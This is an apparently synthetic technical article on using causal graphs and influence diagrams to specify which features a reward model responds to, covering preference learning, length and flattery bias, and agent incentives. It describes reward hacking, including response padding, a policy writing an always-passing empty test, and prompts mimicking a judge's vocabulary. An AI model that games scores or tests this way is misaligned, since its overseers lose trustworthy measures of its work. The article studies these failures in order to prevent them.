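# Using causal graphs to specify what a reward model should respond to

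## Background: reward models and causal graphs

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human judgement. People compare a limited number of responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a second AI system, the policy, then trains on far more scores than people could supply. This training rewards the policy for any property of a response that raises the score, including properties nobody wanted. One proposed remedy comes from the theory of causation. Designers draw a graph of the properties that might affect the score, called features, such as correctness, length or agreement with the user. They mark which features are allowed to affect it, then use the graph to predict what the policy will learn, constrain training and test the result. Designers want the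 score to respond to intended features and ignore unintended ones.

### From human choices to a score

The training data consist of prompts, each with two responses and a label that records which response an annotator preferred. Most work assumes that these choices follow a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2))

Here x is the prompt, r(x,y) is the score of response y, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts r to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where y_w is the response that won and y_l the one that lost. This penalty is close to zero when the winner scores much higher than the loser, and it grows steadily as the loser pulls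 ahead. Developers usually start from a language model that already follows instructions and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, as *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt therefore does not change the fit. This means that a score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another does not show which response is better.

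The penalty also depends only on whether predicted choices match the labels, so a reward model can reduce it by using any feature that improves the match. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 80% of preferred responses are longer than their rivals. A reward model that only counts words then predicts 80% of the labels correctly. It does equally well on new test pairs from the same source, so measuring test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. A policy trained on this score learns to pad its responses. Wang and colleagues argue that more data of the same kind would not help, because a larger sample would reproduce the same pattern in the labels.

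The 80% is an illustration, and current reward models can be much less crude. Earlier work by Singhal and colleagues, which *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reviews, found a strong correlation between score and length. *PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, reports a weaker one. Across 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each, the chosen responses were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the correlation between length and score was 0.31. The longest candidate won on 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. Length still helped predict the score, but too weakly for a word count to replace that reward model.

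### Optimising against the score

Developers put the score to work in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, receives their scores and shifts its parameters towards whatever scored well. The usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref is the model it started from, and KL is a measure of how far the first distribution of responses has moved from the second. The constant β sets the price of moving. The exact solution of this problem multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales. With β = 0.1, padding that adds half a point to the score makes the padded response about 148 times likelier, relative to its unpadded twin, than it was at the start. Small errors in the score can thus become large changes in behaviour.

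The second way, best-of-N sampling, does not change the model's parameters. The developer draws N responses from the same model, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adds a third way, which is to revise a standing prompt repeatedly. In a production case reported there, a revised prompt raised the pass rate on one of an AI judge's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

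Wahi's case is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the designer wanted. Reward hacking can happen without a learned reward model. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) examines coding tasks in which the scorer calls a test function that the policy can define itself. An empty test that always passes earns the same maximum reward as a correct program.

A score that works well on ordinary responses can still fail under optimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, two ordinary ones with probability 0.49 each and a third with probability 0.02. The reward combines true acceptability (weight 0.6) with a spurious score (weight 0.4). Across ordinary samples, it correlates positively with acceptability because the better of the two common outputs also earns the higher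 reward. But the rare output earns the highest reward of all, mainly because of its spurious score. Best-of-N returns it whenever it is among the draws, which happens 2% of the time with one draw, 28% with sixteen and 87% with a hundred.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2023, using a stronger reward model to stand in for true preference. Optimising against a weaker one could eventually lower the stronger model's score, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this happens under both reinforcement learning and best-of-N. The decline is not guaranteed. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under certain conditions, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. That allows steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline that later reverses, although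 the paper calls a rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of selection methods and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) repeats the word. Wahi points out that an imperfect score can be harmless, since one that exceeds true quality by the same constant everywhere still ranks every response correctly. The harm depends on whether the errors are tied to something that optimisation can find and increase.

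### A causal model of the labels

The fact that the longer response wins 80% of comparisons does not tell us whether padding a response would make people more likely to prefer it. Two groups of annotators could produce the same 80% figure for different reasons. The first group judges only quality, and the better response happens to be longer in four pairs out of five. The second group skims and picks the longer response in four pairs out of five, regardless of quality. If someone padded the worse response until it was the longer one, the first group would still reject it, but the second would usually pick it. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) illustrates the same point with two genes that correlate equally with a bodily trait. Knocking out one gene reduces the trait, but knocking out the other has no effect, because that gene and the trait are correlated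 only through a common cause.

A structural causal model is a notation for distinguishing such situations. It has one equation per variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything left out. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph.

Take a small example. Annotators write their own prompts, and each compares the answer with a short standard reply. Four variables describe a comparison: the *quality* of the answer, its *length*, the *annotator* (expert or lay reader) and the *label* (whether the annotator preferred the answer to the short reply). Five arrows connect them:

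- quality → length, because a thorough answer takes more words;
- annotator → length, because experts ask niche questions that draw long replies;
- quality → label, because annotators prefer good answers;
- length → label, because annotators also favour long answers as such;
- annotator → label, because experts lean towards detail.

The two arrows out of *annotator* follow a case in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar in which medical experts both elicit replies full of jargon and prefer them. A graph like this one, which shows how the preference labels came about, is a labelling graph.

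An *arrow* from length to label means that, for at least some fixed quality and annotator, changing the length alone would change the label. Under this reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) sets out, a missing arrow is as much an assumption as a drawn one. The example has no arrow between quality and annotator, which means assuming that neither affects the other and that no omitted variable affects both.

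An *intervention*, written do(X=x), sets a variable to a value by force and leaves every other equation alone. Let the equation for length be

length = 100 + 50 · quality + 100 · annotator + noise

with quality 1 for a good answer and 0 for a poor one, annotator 1 for an expert and 0 for a lay reader, and noise that averages zero. Then do(length = 250) replaces the whole right-hand side by 250 and deletes the two arrows that point into length. An editor who stretched or trimmed every answer to 250 words without touching its quality would be carrying it out. Coming across a 250-word answer is another matter, since its length is evidence that the answer is good and that an expert asked for it. The two cases differ in their weights:

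P(label | do(length = n)) = Σ P(quality, annotator) · P(label | n, quality, annotator)

where the sum runs over every combination of quality and annotator. The ordinary conditional probability, P(label | length = n), has the same form but weights each combination by how often it occurs among answers of length n. The gap between the two results is the part of length's association with approval that padding would not reproduce.

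A *counterfactual* describes what would have happened in one particular case had something about it been different. Suppose a lay reader received a good answer of 190 words, and we want to know how long it would have been had it been poor. We first work out the noise for this answer, which was 40 because the equation gives 150 words without noise. We then set quality to 0 and recompute the length with the same noise, which gives 140 words. An intervention that made answers for lay readers poor would give 100 words on average, because that calculation doesn't use the noise for this particular answer. Nobody can observe the same answer both ways, so counterfactual claims depend more on the equations than the other two kinds do. They are also the claims a designer most wants to make about a reward model, for instance that a response would have received the same score had it been half as long.

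### Paths, adjustment and selection

Any path of arrows between two variables can make them correlate, and how an analyst should handle a path depends on the variable in its middle.

A *confounder* is a common cause. The annotator confounds length and label, since experts bring about long answers and also lean towards approving them, so the two would correlate even if nobody cared about length. Comparing experts only with experts, and lay readers only with lay readers, removes this contribution. (Quality confounds the same pair, and needs the same treatment.)

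A *mediator* is a variable through which one variable affects another. Quality affects the label partly through length, because good answers are longer and annotators like longer answers. Comparing only answers of equal length leaves out this part of quality's effect.

A *collider* is a common effect of two or more variables. Length is a collider here because quality and annotator both affect it. A path through a collider transmits no association unless we adjust for the collider. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) explains that adjusting for it opens a non-causal path between its causes. Among answers of a given length, a poor one is more likely to have come from an expert's prompt, because something other than quality must account for its length.

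A variable's role depends on the path. Length is a mediator on quality → length → label and a collider on quality → length ← annotator. Controlling for length therefore blocks part of the effect of quality on the label and also creates an association between quality and the annotator.

*Selection* produces the same distortion, without any deliberate adjustment, when a collider affects which cases enter the data. Suppose a developer has 400 answers, 100 for each combination of good or poor answer and expert or lay annotator, so experts judged half of the good answers and half of the poor ones. The developer then keeps only the answers that annotators preferred: 90 of the good answers judged by experts, 60 of the good ones judged by lay readers, 60 of the poor ones judged by experts and 10 of the poor ones judged by lay readers. Experts judged 60% of the good answers that remain and 86% of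 the poor ones. Quality and annotator type are now correlated, although nothing about how people write or judge answers links them.

These rules combine into one test, *d-separation*, that an analyst can run on the graph alone. A set of variables blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that is in the set, or a collider such that neither it nor anything downstream of it is in the set. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and the model implies that they are independent when the analyst holds the set fixed. In the example, every path from quality to annotator contains a collider, either length or label, so the two are independent as long as the analyst conditions on nothing. Length and label are never d-separated, because an arrow joins them directly. If that arrow were removed, quality and annotator together would d-separate them. A designer who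 believes that annotators do not care about length as such can therefore check whether length is independent of the label among answers of equal quality judged by the same kind of annotator.

### Three lines of work

The use of causal graphs in reward modelling draws on decision analysis, the study of agent incentives, and research on invariance in machine learning. Decision analysts drew influence diagrams, which are graphs with added nodes for a decision and for the utility that depends on it, to help people choose well. The related idea of the value of information goes back to Howard in 1966. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues used these diagrams to predict what a machine learning system will do when it trains on a given objective, including which variables it has an incentive to respond to or to control. Research on invariance began with the problem that models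 fail when their surroundings change. For example, a vision system that rarely met cows on beaches in its training data may not recognise one there. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen argue for models built on mechanisms that stay the same across such changes, and Wang and colleagues apply a related requirement, counterfactual invariance, to reward scores. For a designer, all three fields bear on which features should be able to change the score and what a policy will do with the ones that can.

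## Writing the specification as a graph

The labelling graph has an arrow from length to label because annotators favour long answers. A designer who does not want the reward model to inherit that preference needs another graph, called a specification graph, in which the score replaces the label and there is no arrow from length to the score. The specification graph has one node for the score and one for each feature the designer has considered. Only features with an arrow into the score are allowed to affect it directly.

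Suppose an assistant answers factual questions, and its designer picks five features of an answer, namely correctness, completeness, readability, length and flattery (praise of the user). The designer draws arrows into the score from correctness, completeness and readability, but not from length or flattery. The designer also draws arrows between features, because changing one often changes another. Complete answers take more words, and extra words make an answer harder to read. The arrows between features are empirical claims that someone could check by rewriting answers, whereas the arrows into the score are requirements that a reward model can meet or violate.

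### Direct and total effects

The score responds to a feature if intervening on that feature would change the score. The size of the change depends on whether the other features change too. The *total effect* of adding 100 words includes any points the answer loses by becoming harder to read. The *direct effect* excludes that loss because it holds readability and every other feature fixed.

Let completeness be 1 for a complete answer and 0 for an incomplete one, and suppose a reward model has learned the last of these equations (correctness and flattery stay constant throughout):

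length = 100 + 50 · completeness + noise

readability = 5 − 0.01 · length

score = 2 · completeness + readability + 0.02 · length

Adding 100 words raises the score by 2 points directly and lowers it by 1 point through readability, for a total gain of 1 point. The designer's graph forbids the direct effect of 0.02 points per word but allows the effect through readability. A reward model that met the specification would therefore lower the score by 1 point for 100 words of padding. Requiring a total effect of zero would be a worse specification, because a reward model could meet it by adding 0.01 points per word to cancel the loss from readability.

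Even the corrected reward model would give longer answers higher scores on average, because complete answers are 50 words longer than incomplete ones and would score 1.5 points more. Forbidding an arrow from length to score rules out a direct effect but doesn't remove this kind of correlation.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines two kinds of direct effect, which differ in how the other features are held fixed. The controlled direct effect sets them to values the analyst chooses, while the natural direct effect leaves them at the values they would have had without the change. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the untreated patient takes no aspirin, but the controlled direct effect is not zero if the analyst fixes aspirin at a normal dose. A reward model could behave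 the same way by giving longer answers higher scores only when they also flatter the user. Tests on unflattering answers would then find no effect of length, so a missing arrow has to mean that the direct effect is zero at every setting of the other features.

Averages can hide a forbidden effect too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define a reward model's responsiveness to an attribute as

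E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))]

where y(1) and y(0) are two versions of a response that differ only in that attribute. A reward model that adds a point for length on technical prompts and deducts one on casual prompts would average zero if the two kinds of prompt were equally common. The effect of adding an attribute to responses that lack it can also differ substantially from the effect of removing it from responses that have it, as Reber and colleagues note.

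### One feature in three graphs

Flattery shows why a designer needs more than one graph. Wang and colleagues point out that annotators may favour flattering responses without meaning to. If so, the labelling graph needs an arrow from flattery to the label, but the specification graph of a designer who wants honest answers should not have one. A third graph, the optimisation graph, describes what happens once training on the score begins. The policy's output affects the features, which affect the score through whatever the reward model has learned. Whether this graph has an arrow from flattery to the score depends on the particular reward model.

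If a designer copies the labelling graph into the specification, a policy that flatters will satisfy the specification. If the designer instead treats the specification as a description of the labels, they assume that annotators ignore flattery because they should. They will then mistake any influence of flattery for random error and expect more data to average it out, but a larger sample would contain the same bias.

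The least obvious mistake is to infer the optimisation graph from the labelling graph. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) constructs a case in which human preference depends only on content, so length has no arrow into the label. The reward model receives a noisy measurement of the content and the exact length. If length rises with content, length carries information about content that the measurement misses, so training gives it weight.

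For example, suppose that, in standardised units, preference is twice the content plus noise and length is content plus noise. Suppose also that content, its measurement error and the noise in length have the same variance. The best linear prediction of preference is then two-thirds of measured content plus two-thirds of length. Adding three units of padding therefore raises the predicted preference by two units, although no annotator cares about length and an audit of the annotators would find nothing wrong. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) calls this failure "causal Goodhart", in which a reward relies on features that correlate with the label without causing it.

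An arrow in one graph can also be missing from the other. The type of annotator affects the labels, but a policy trained on a finished reward model cannot change who labelled the data, so it cannot exploit the annotator type.

### Five published graphs

Methods that use such graphs for reward models differ in what they expect the designer to know. Wang and colleagues need the designer to name the unintended feature. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called CROME that needs the intended features, which a language model lists, and leaves the unintended ones unnamed.

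The other three graphs need neither list. RRM, by Liu and colleagues, separates what depends on the prompt from what depends only on the responses. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CARP, which looks for the intention behind the prompt. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, in which training divides the reward model's internal representation into two blocks.

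| Graph | Nodes | Wanted arrow | Unwanted arrow | Main assumptions | Designer must name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Z, unintended factor; T, prompt and response; R, true reward; L, label | R → L | Z → L | Labels follow true reward, with a bias from Z; an invariant score is independent of Z | The unintended feature |
| RRM (Liu and colleagues) | X, prompt; Y1 and Y2, responses; S, contextual signal; A, context-free artefact; C, label | S → C | A → C | S and A capture everything that affects the label; variables are independent in the data exactly where the graph separates them | Neither |
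| CROME (Srivastava and colleagues) | Q, question; C(A), intended attributes of the answer; SP(A), unintended attributes; R, true reward | C(A) → R | SP(A) → R | Question and intended attributes fix the reward, in a way that stays the same across labellers and answer generators | The intended features |
| CARP (Lu and colleagues) | X, prompt; W, intention in the prompt; Z, artefact; Y, response; R, reward model | W → R | None singled out; the aim is to strengthen W → R | Z is independent of W and X; their contributions to the response's embedding add up | Neither |
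| CausalRM (Yang and colleagues) | x and y, prompt and response; z^c, causal block; z^nc, non-causal block; r, predicted reward | z^c → r | z^nc → r | z^c is enough to predict the reward; z^nc has no effect on the true reward | Neither |

The graphs end in different nodes, so arrows that look alike mean different things. Wang et al. and Liu et al. draw arrows into the human label, so their unwanted arrow is a claim about annotators that evidence could support or undermine. In CROME, the final node is the true reward, and unintended attributes have no arrow into it by definition. In CausalRM, the unwanted arrow represents a fault in a trained model.

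Some of the assumptions are stronger than they look. Wang and colleagues split the prompt and response into parts, one of which Z does not affect, and an invariant score can depend only on that part. They infer that such a score must be independent of Z, but this follows only if nothing else links Z to that part. In the example above, a score based only on completeness would be acceptable to the designer and would still vary with length.

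RRM separates features that depend on the prompt from those that don't, so the designer doesn't have to list artefacts such as length, bold type or stock opening phrases. This division is also a judgement about which features are good. Correct grammar would count as an artefact even though it is good whatever the question, and agreement with an opinion stated in the prompt would count as contextual.

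CROME relies on the relation between intended attributes and reward staying the same when other people label the answers or another system writes them. But an effect can be stable without being one the designer wants. If nearly all labellers enjoy flattery, its effect on reward is stable too, and only the list of intended attributes excludes it. Srivastava and colleagues accept that intended and unintended attributes can affect each other in either direction, but their theoretical result assumes that no intended attribute affects an unintended one. The result therefore does not cover cases where making an answer clearer changes its length.

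CARP in effect has one intended feature, how well the response matches what the prompt asks for. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with safety when the prompt asks for something harmful and the right response is a refusal, so they switch the signal off in extreme cases. They also warn that it may reward an answer that is on topic but false. CARP's independence assumption is also doubtful, because requests for code, for example, lead to a particular format.

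In CausalRM, the human labels, rather than the designer, determine which features count as causal. Training moves information that predicts the labels into the causal block and out of the other one. Flattery that reliably wins comparisons would therefore tend to end up among the causal factors. Yang and colleagues describe spurious features as ones "not causally related to human labels", which is a criterion for the labelling graph. Flattery that sways annotators does cause their labels, so it isn't spurious by this criterion, even though a designer may want the score to ignore it.

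### What data cannot confirm

Wang and colleagues write that their method allows a reward model to learn "true" causality, but concede in a footnote that "true" stands for "the user's belief about what is true". No number of comparisons could establish that praise ought to leave the score unchanged, even if they established that praise wins votes.

Two developers might buy the same preference data. One is building a reading tutor for young children and counts encouragement as an intended feature, while the other is building a code review tool and wants encouragement to have no effect. They can agree on every arrow in the labelling graph and still need different specifications.

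A survey could ask annotators what they think of their own choices, including whether they want to be flattered, and their answers would be useful evidence. But somebody would still have to decide whether what annotators say on reflection should override what they chose when comparing responses, and whose reflections count.

Naming the nodes also involves choices. Reber and colleagues use a language model to rewrite responses, and observe that asking it to make a response "more helpful" changes a different attribute than asking it to make the response more helpful and add relevant information. So two designers could both allow an arrow from helpfulness but mean different things by "helpfulness".

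The broader machine learning literature treats this question loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found that only 12 (4%) used a causal definition of a spurious correlation. More often, papers called a correlation spurious because it would not hold on new data (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), could do harm (28%) or was not one a human would use (18%). Some papers gave several of these reasons. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what the developer intends. In their example, tides and moonlight correlate because the phase of the moon affects both, so a model might predict one from the other fairly well even though the tide does not cause the moonlight. A developer may therefore want a model to use a non-causal correlation, and may also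 want it to ignore a causal effect, such as that of flattery on annotators.

Earlier work on fairness also had to decide which causal paths are acceptable. In a college admissions example, *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) considers women who are rejected more often because of the courses they apply for. The paper calls this acceptable if the applicant controls the choice of course, and presents that as its authors' own judgement. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) builds such judgements into a definition: a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the sensitive attribute been different along the unfair paths only. A designer who lets length lower the score through readability, but not raise it directly, is marking paths in the same way. Causal language does not settle which paths are acceptable, but it can make the value judgements more explicit, as *Prediction-Based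 Decisions and Fairness* (2018) argues, so that other people can dispute a particular arrow.

### Length penalties and rubrics

A designer who worries only about length could skip the graph and subtract a fixed amount for each word. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.02 points per word would remove the forbidden term exactly, but that number is hard to find. Suppose half the answers are complete and the noise in length has a standard deviation of 25 words. Across these answers, the score rises by 0.03 points per word because longer answers are more often complete. A designer who sets the penalty at 0.03 to remove the correlation overcorrects, and completing an answer then gains only 1 point instead of the 1.5 it should gain under the specification.

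Real reward models show a similar trade-off. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested a penalty of 0.001 points per character on RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired responses. The penalty raised a 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy from 49.8% to 59.6% on hard pairs, where the better response has the plainer style, but lowered it from 88.4% to 82.4% on easy pairs, where the better response is more stylish.

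Their own method applies Pearl's distinction by treating the ordinary difference between two scores as a total effect, part of which passes through neurons whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold type. Fixing those neurons at their median values gives an estimate of the controlled direct effect. This avoided the loss on easy pairs, but accuracy on hard pairs fell to 49.0%. Despite its causal justification, the method was less accurate overall than the length penalty, at 71.2% compared with 73.0%. With a smaller reward model, the method gained about 2 points on hard pairs and the penalty gained more than 5.

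A weighted rubric covers more features than a penalty does. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes an ideal reward in terms of quality dimensions, such as factual accuracy, coherence, politeness and length. Each dimension has a weight that depends on the prompt and responses, close to one if it matters and close to zero if it doesn't. A graph alone lacks this information, because an arrow from correctness to the score doesn't specify how much correctness should count, or even whether it should raise the score. For some features, simply permitting or forbidding an arrow is also too coarse. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) contrasts punctuation in a review, which a sentiment classifier can ignore, with negation words, which even an ideal reader must use and whose effect depends on context.

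A graph also shows how the features relate to each other and how each one affects the score. Suppose a language model grades answers using a rubric that gives completeness a weight of one and length a weight of zero. If the grader tends to mistake long answers for complete ones, padding still raises the score, even though every weight is what the designer intended. On a graph, the designer can draw actual completeness and the grader's estimate of it as separate nodes, with an arrow from length to the estimate, so that the path from padding to the score is visible.

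## What the graph predicts about incentives

A path from padding to the score matters because training tends to find it. Fitting the reward model searches for the scores that best match the labels, and training the policy searches for the responses that score best. A *causal influence diagram* (CID) adds such a search to a causal graph. It has a decision node for what an agent chooses and a utility node for what the agent maximises. The agent can be a person, a model or a training process. Arrows into the decision node show what the agent observes before choosing. All other arrows have their usual causal meaning.

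The decision node has no equation. A decision rule supplies one by assigning a decision to every possible observation, which turns the diagram into an ordinary structural causal model. A rule is optimal if no other rule gives a higher expected utility.

Everitt and colleagues define four concepts on these diagrams and give a test for each that uses only the arrows. Since the arrows don't determine the equations, the tests can only determine whether an incentive is possible. A graph *admits* an incentive if at least one set of equations that fits the graph produces it. The tests are sound, meaning that a graph that fails one does not admit the incentive, and complete, meaning that a graph that passes does admit it.

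The running example is a university that uses a model to predict its applicants' grades. Race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade. The model observes an applicant's high school and gender, and its decision is the grade it predicts. Its utility is accuracy, which depends on the predicted and actual grades. In this imaginary cohort, gender has no effect on education or grades.

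### Information the agent can use

A variable X has *value of information* if observing it before the decision D would raise the best achievable expected utility:

max E[U] with the arrow X → D > max E[U] without it

The definition leaves out variables that the decision affects, because nobody can observe a consequence in advance.

A graph admits value of information for X if and only if X is d-connected (that is, not d-separated) to a utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. If X is d-separated from the utility, the two are independent given the decision and the other observations, so learning X does not change the expected utility of any decision and can't help the agent choose. The other half of the proof is harder, as Carey (2024) explains in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. Being d-connected only means that X can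 carry information about the utility, and that information is useless if it raises or lowers the expected utility of every decision equally. The proof therefore has to construct equations under which the agent gets lower expected utility by ignoring X.

In the grade example, education has value of information because it affects the grade and the model doesn't observe it. Race has no value of information because it affects the grade only through the high school, which the model observes.

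An observation that passes this test is *requisite*. High school is requisite because it affects the grade through education. Gender is not, because its only arrow leads to the prediction, which the test holds fixed. Deleting the arrows into the decision from all non-requisite observations gives the *minimal reduction* of the graph. At least one optimal rule uses only the observations that still have arrows into the decision. In this example, the only arrow removed is the one from gender to the predicted grade.

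Value of information takes no account of whether the information can reach the agent. A pilot whose altitude sensors have failed for good would still benefit from knowing the altitude, to take an example from Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, but cannot respond to it. A *response incentive* requires an actual response. It exists on X if, under every optimal rule, there is some intervention X = x and some setting ε of the noise terms for which

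D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε)

where D_x is the decision the rule would produce after the intervention.

The graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision. Without such a path, X can influence the decision only through observations that an optimal rule can ignore, so some optimal rule doesn't respond to X. If there is a path, some choice of equations carries useful information from X along it, and every optimal rule must then respond to X.

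Race admits a response incentive through the high school, even though it has no value of information. Education would have value of information, but it admits no response incentive because no directed path leads from it to the prediction.

### Counterfactual fairness

The response incentive on race has a direct consequence for fairness. A decision rule is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute A if

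P(D_a′ = d | o, a) = P(D = d | o, a)

for every decision d, every observation o, and every pair of values a and a′ of the attribute. In words, an applicant with these observed features and this race would have faced the same distribution of predictions had their race been different. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal rules violate this condition if and only if A has a response incentive.

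An earlier result from the fairness literature establishes only whether unfairness is possible, which it is whenever the attribute lies upstream of the decision. Race and gender are both upstream, but the response incentive test distinguishes them. A poorly trained model might discriminate by gender, but this would not improve its accuracy, whereas maximising accuracy can require discriminating by race. The university can remove the incentive by withholding the applicant's high school from the model. The model's only input would then be gender, which carries no information about grades, so it could do no better than predict the same grade for everyone.

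A designer who forbids an arrow from flattery to the score makes a similar demand, with flattery in place of race. Some training methods turn that demand into an independence condition on the scores.

### Variables the agent can influence

The other two concepts concern control. X has *value of control* if the best achievable expected utility would rise were the agent also allowed to choose the equation for X:

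max over rules of E[U] < max over rules and equations g of E[U_g]

An agent can benefit from control over X if and only if the graph's minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node. Setting X matters only if it affects the utility, and an effect that passes through an observation the agent can ignore doesn't count. The path may go through the decision or around it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that recommends calorie intake from a step count. The system could benefit from control over the step count, which would give it better information, or over physical activity, which affects fitness directly.

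Value of control includes influence that the agent does not have. A chess program would gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, as Carey, Langlois and colleagues point out, even if no move could bring that about. An *instrumental control incentive* exists only where the agent's own decision can influence X to some effect. Let X_d be the value X would take under an alternative decision d, and let U_{X_d} be the utility if X took that value while everything else followed from the actual decision. The incentive exists if, for every optimal rule, there is an observation o and an alternative d such that

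E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o]

The difference between the two sides is Pearl's natural indirect effect, the part of the decision's effect on utility that passes through X. An incentive requires a directed path in the graph from the decision through X to a utility node, because without one, swapping in X_d cannot change the utility. If such a path exists, letting each variable on it copy the one before it produces an incentive.

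In this example, the predicted grade affects only accuracy, so the model has no instrumental control incentive on any variable that describes the student. The model would be more accurate if every student earned the same grade, but its predictions cannot make that happen. If the university showed students their predicted grades, and those with low predictions gave up studying, the graph would need an arrow from the prediction to education. That arrow would complete a path to accuracy, and the model could increase its accuracy by making pessimistic predictions that came true.

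This table gives the verdict for each variable, where "yes" means that the original graph admits the incentive.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gender | No | No | No | No |
| High school | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Education | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Grade | Yes | No | Yes | No |

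The tests can also compare training methods before anyone runs them. *MONA* (2025) does this for agents that act over many steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects all later states and, through them, all later rewards, so the agent has an incentive to control all those states. The paper's alternative trains each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The only remaining paths from an action to its training signal run through the next state, so the agent has no incentive to control the states after that.

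### Fitting the reward model

Everitt and colleagues illustrate their theory with grade prediction and content recommendation. Applying it to a reward model trained on preference labels is an extrapolation, and it requires two diagrams because the reward model and the policy optimise different objectives.

Both can share one set of features. As before, annotators compare each answer with a short standard reply, but these annotators do not care about length. The arrows are:

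- correctness → label, because annotators prefer correct answers;
- flattery → label, because they also favour praise;
- annotator bias → label, because some of them like praise more than others;
- correctness → length, because correct answers tend to include an explanation;
- correctness → signs of correctness, which are citations, worked steps and anything else the reward model can recognise;
- signs of correctness, length and flattery → score.

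In the first problem, the decision is the score and the utility is agreement with the label. The last line of the list therefore shows what the reward model observes. It does not observe correctness itself or which annotator supplied the label.

All three observations are requisite. Flattery affects the label directly. Signs of correctness and length both carry information about correctness, which affects the label, and neither makes the other redundant because both are imperfect. The minimal reduction is thus the same as the original graph, and it admits response incentives on all three, as well as on correctness. Annotator bias has value of information, since knowing who supplied a label would help to predict it, but it admits no response incentive because it has no directed path to the score. (If annotators also wrote the prompts, and those who enjoy praise tended to elicit it, an arrow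 from annotator bias to flattery would create one.)

The designer's specification forbids arrows into the score from length and flattery, but an optimally fitted reward model can still use both. It can use flattery because annotators reward flattery, and a more accurate measure of correctness would not change that. Length is useful only because the model's measure of correctness is imperfect, as in the earlier example with a noisy measurement of content. If the model could check answers against a key, correctness would block the only path between length and the label, and the incentive to use length would disappear.

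### When the labels ignore a feature and the score does not

Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, analyse the same problem in models that make predictions about people. They define *introduced total variation* as the absolute difference between two groups' average predictions minus the absolute difference between their average labels. A positive value means that the model has widened a gap between the groups or created one.

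In one of their examples, a model predicts who will pass the final test of a music course. Half of the men and half of the women have high aptitude. Regardless of sex, 95% of high-aptitude students and 5% of the others pass the final test. The model's only input is the result of an initial test that is biased against women. All high-aptitude men pass this initial test, but only 90% of high-aptitude women do. Among low-aptitude students, 5% of each sex pass it. The most accurate prediction, measured by squared error, is a 90.5% chance of passing the final for those who passed the initial test and about 10% for those who failed it. The average prediction is then 52% for men and 48% for women, although exactly half of each group passes the final.

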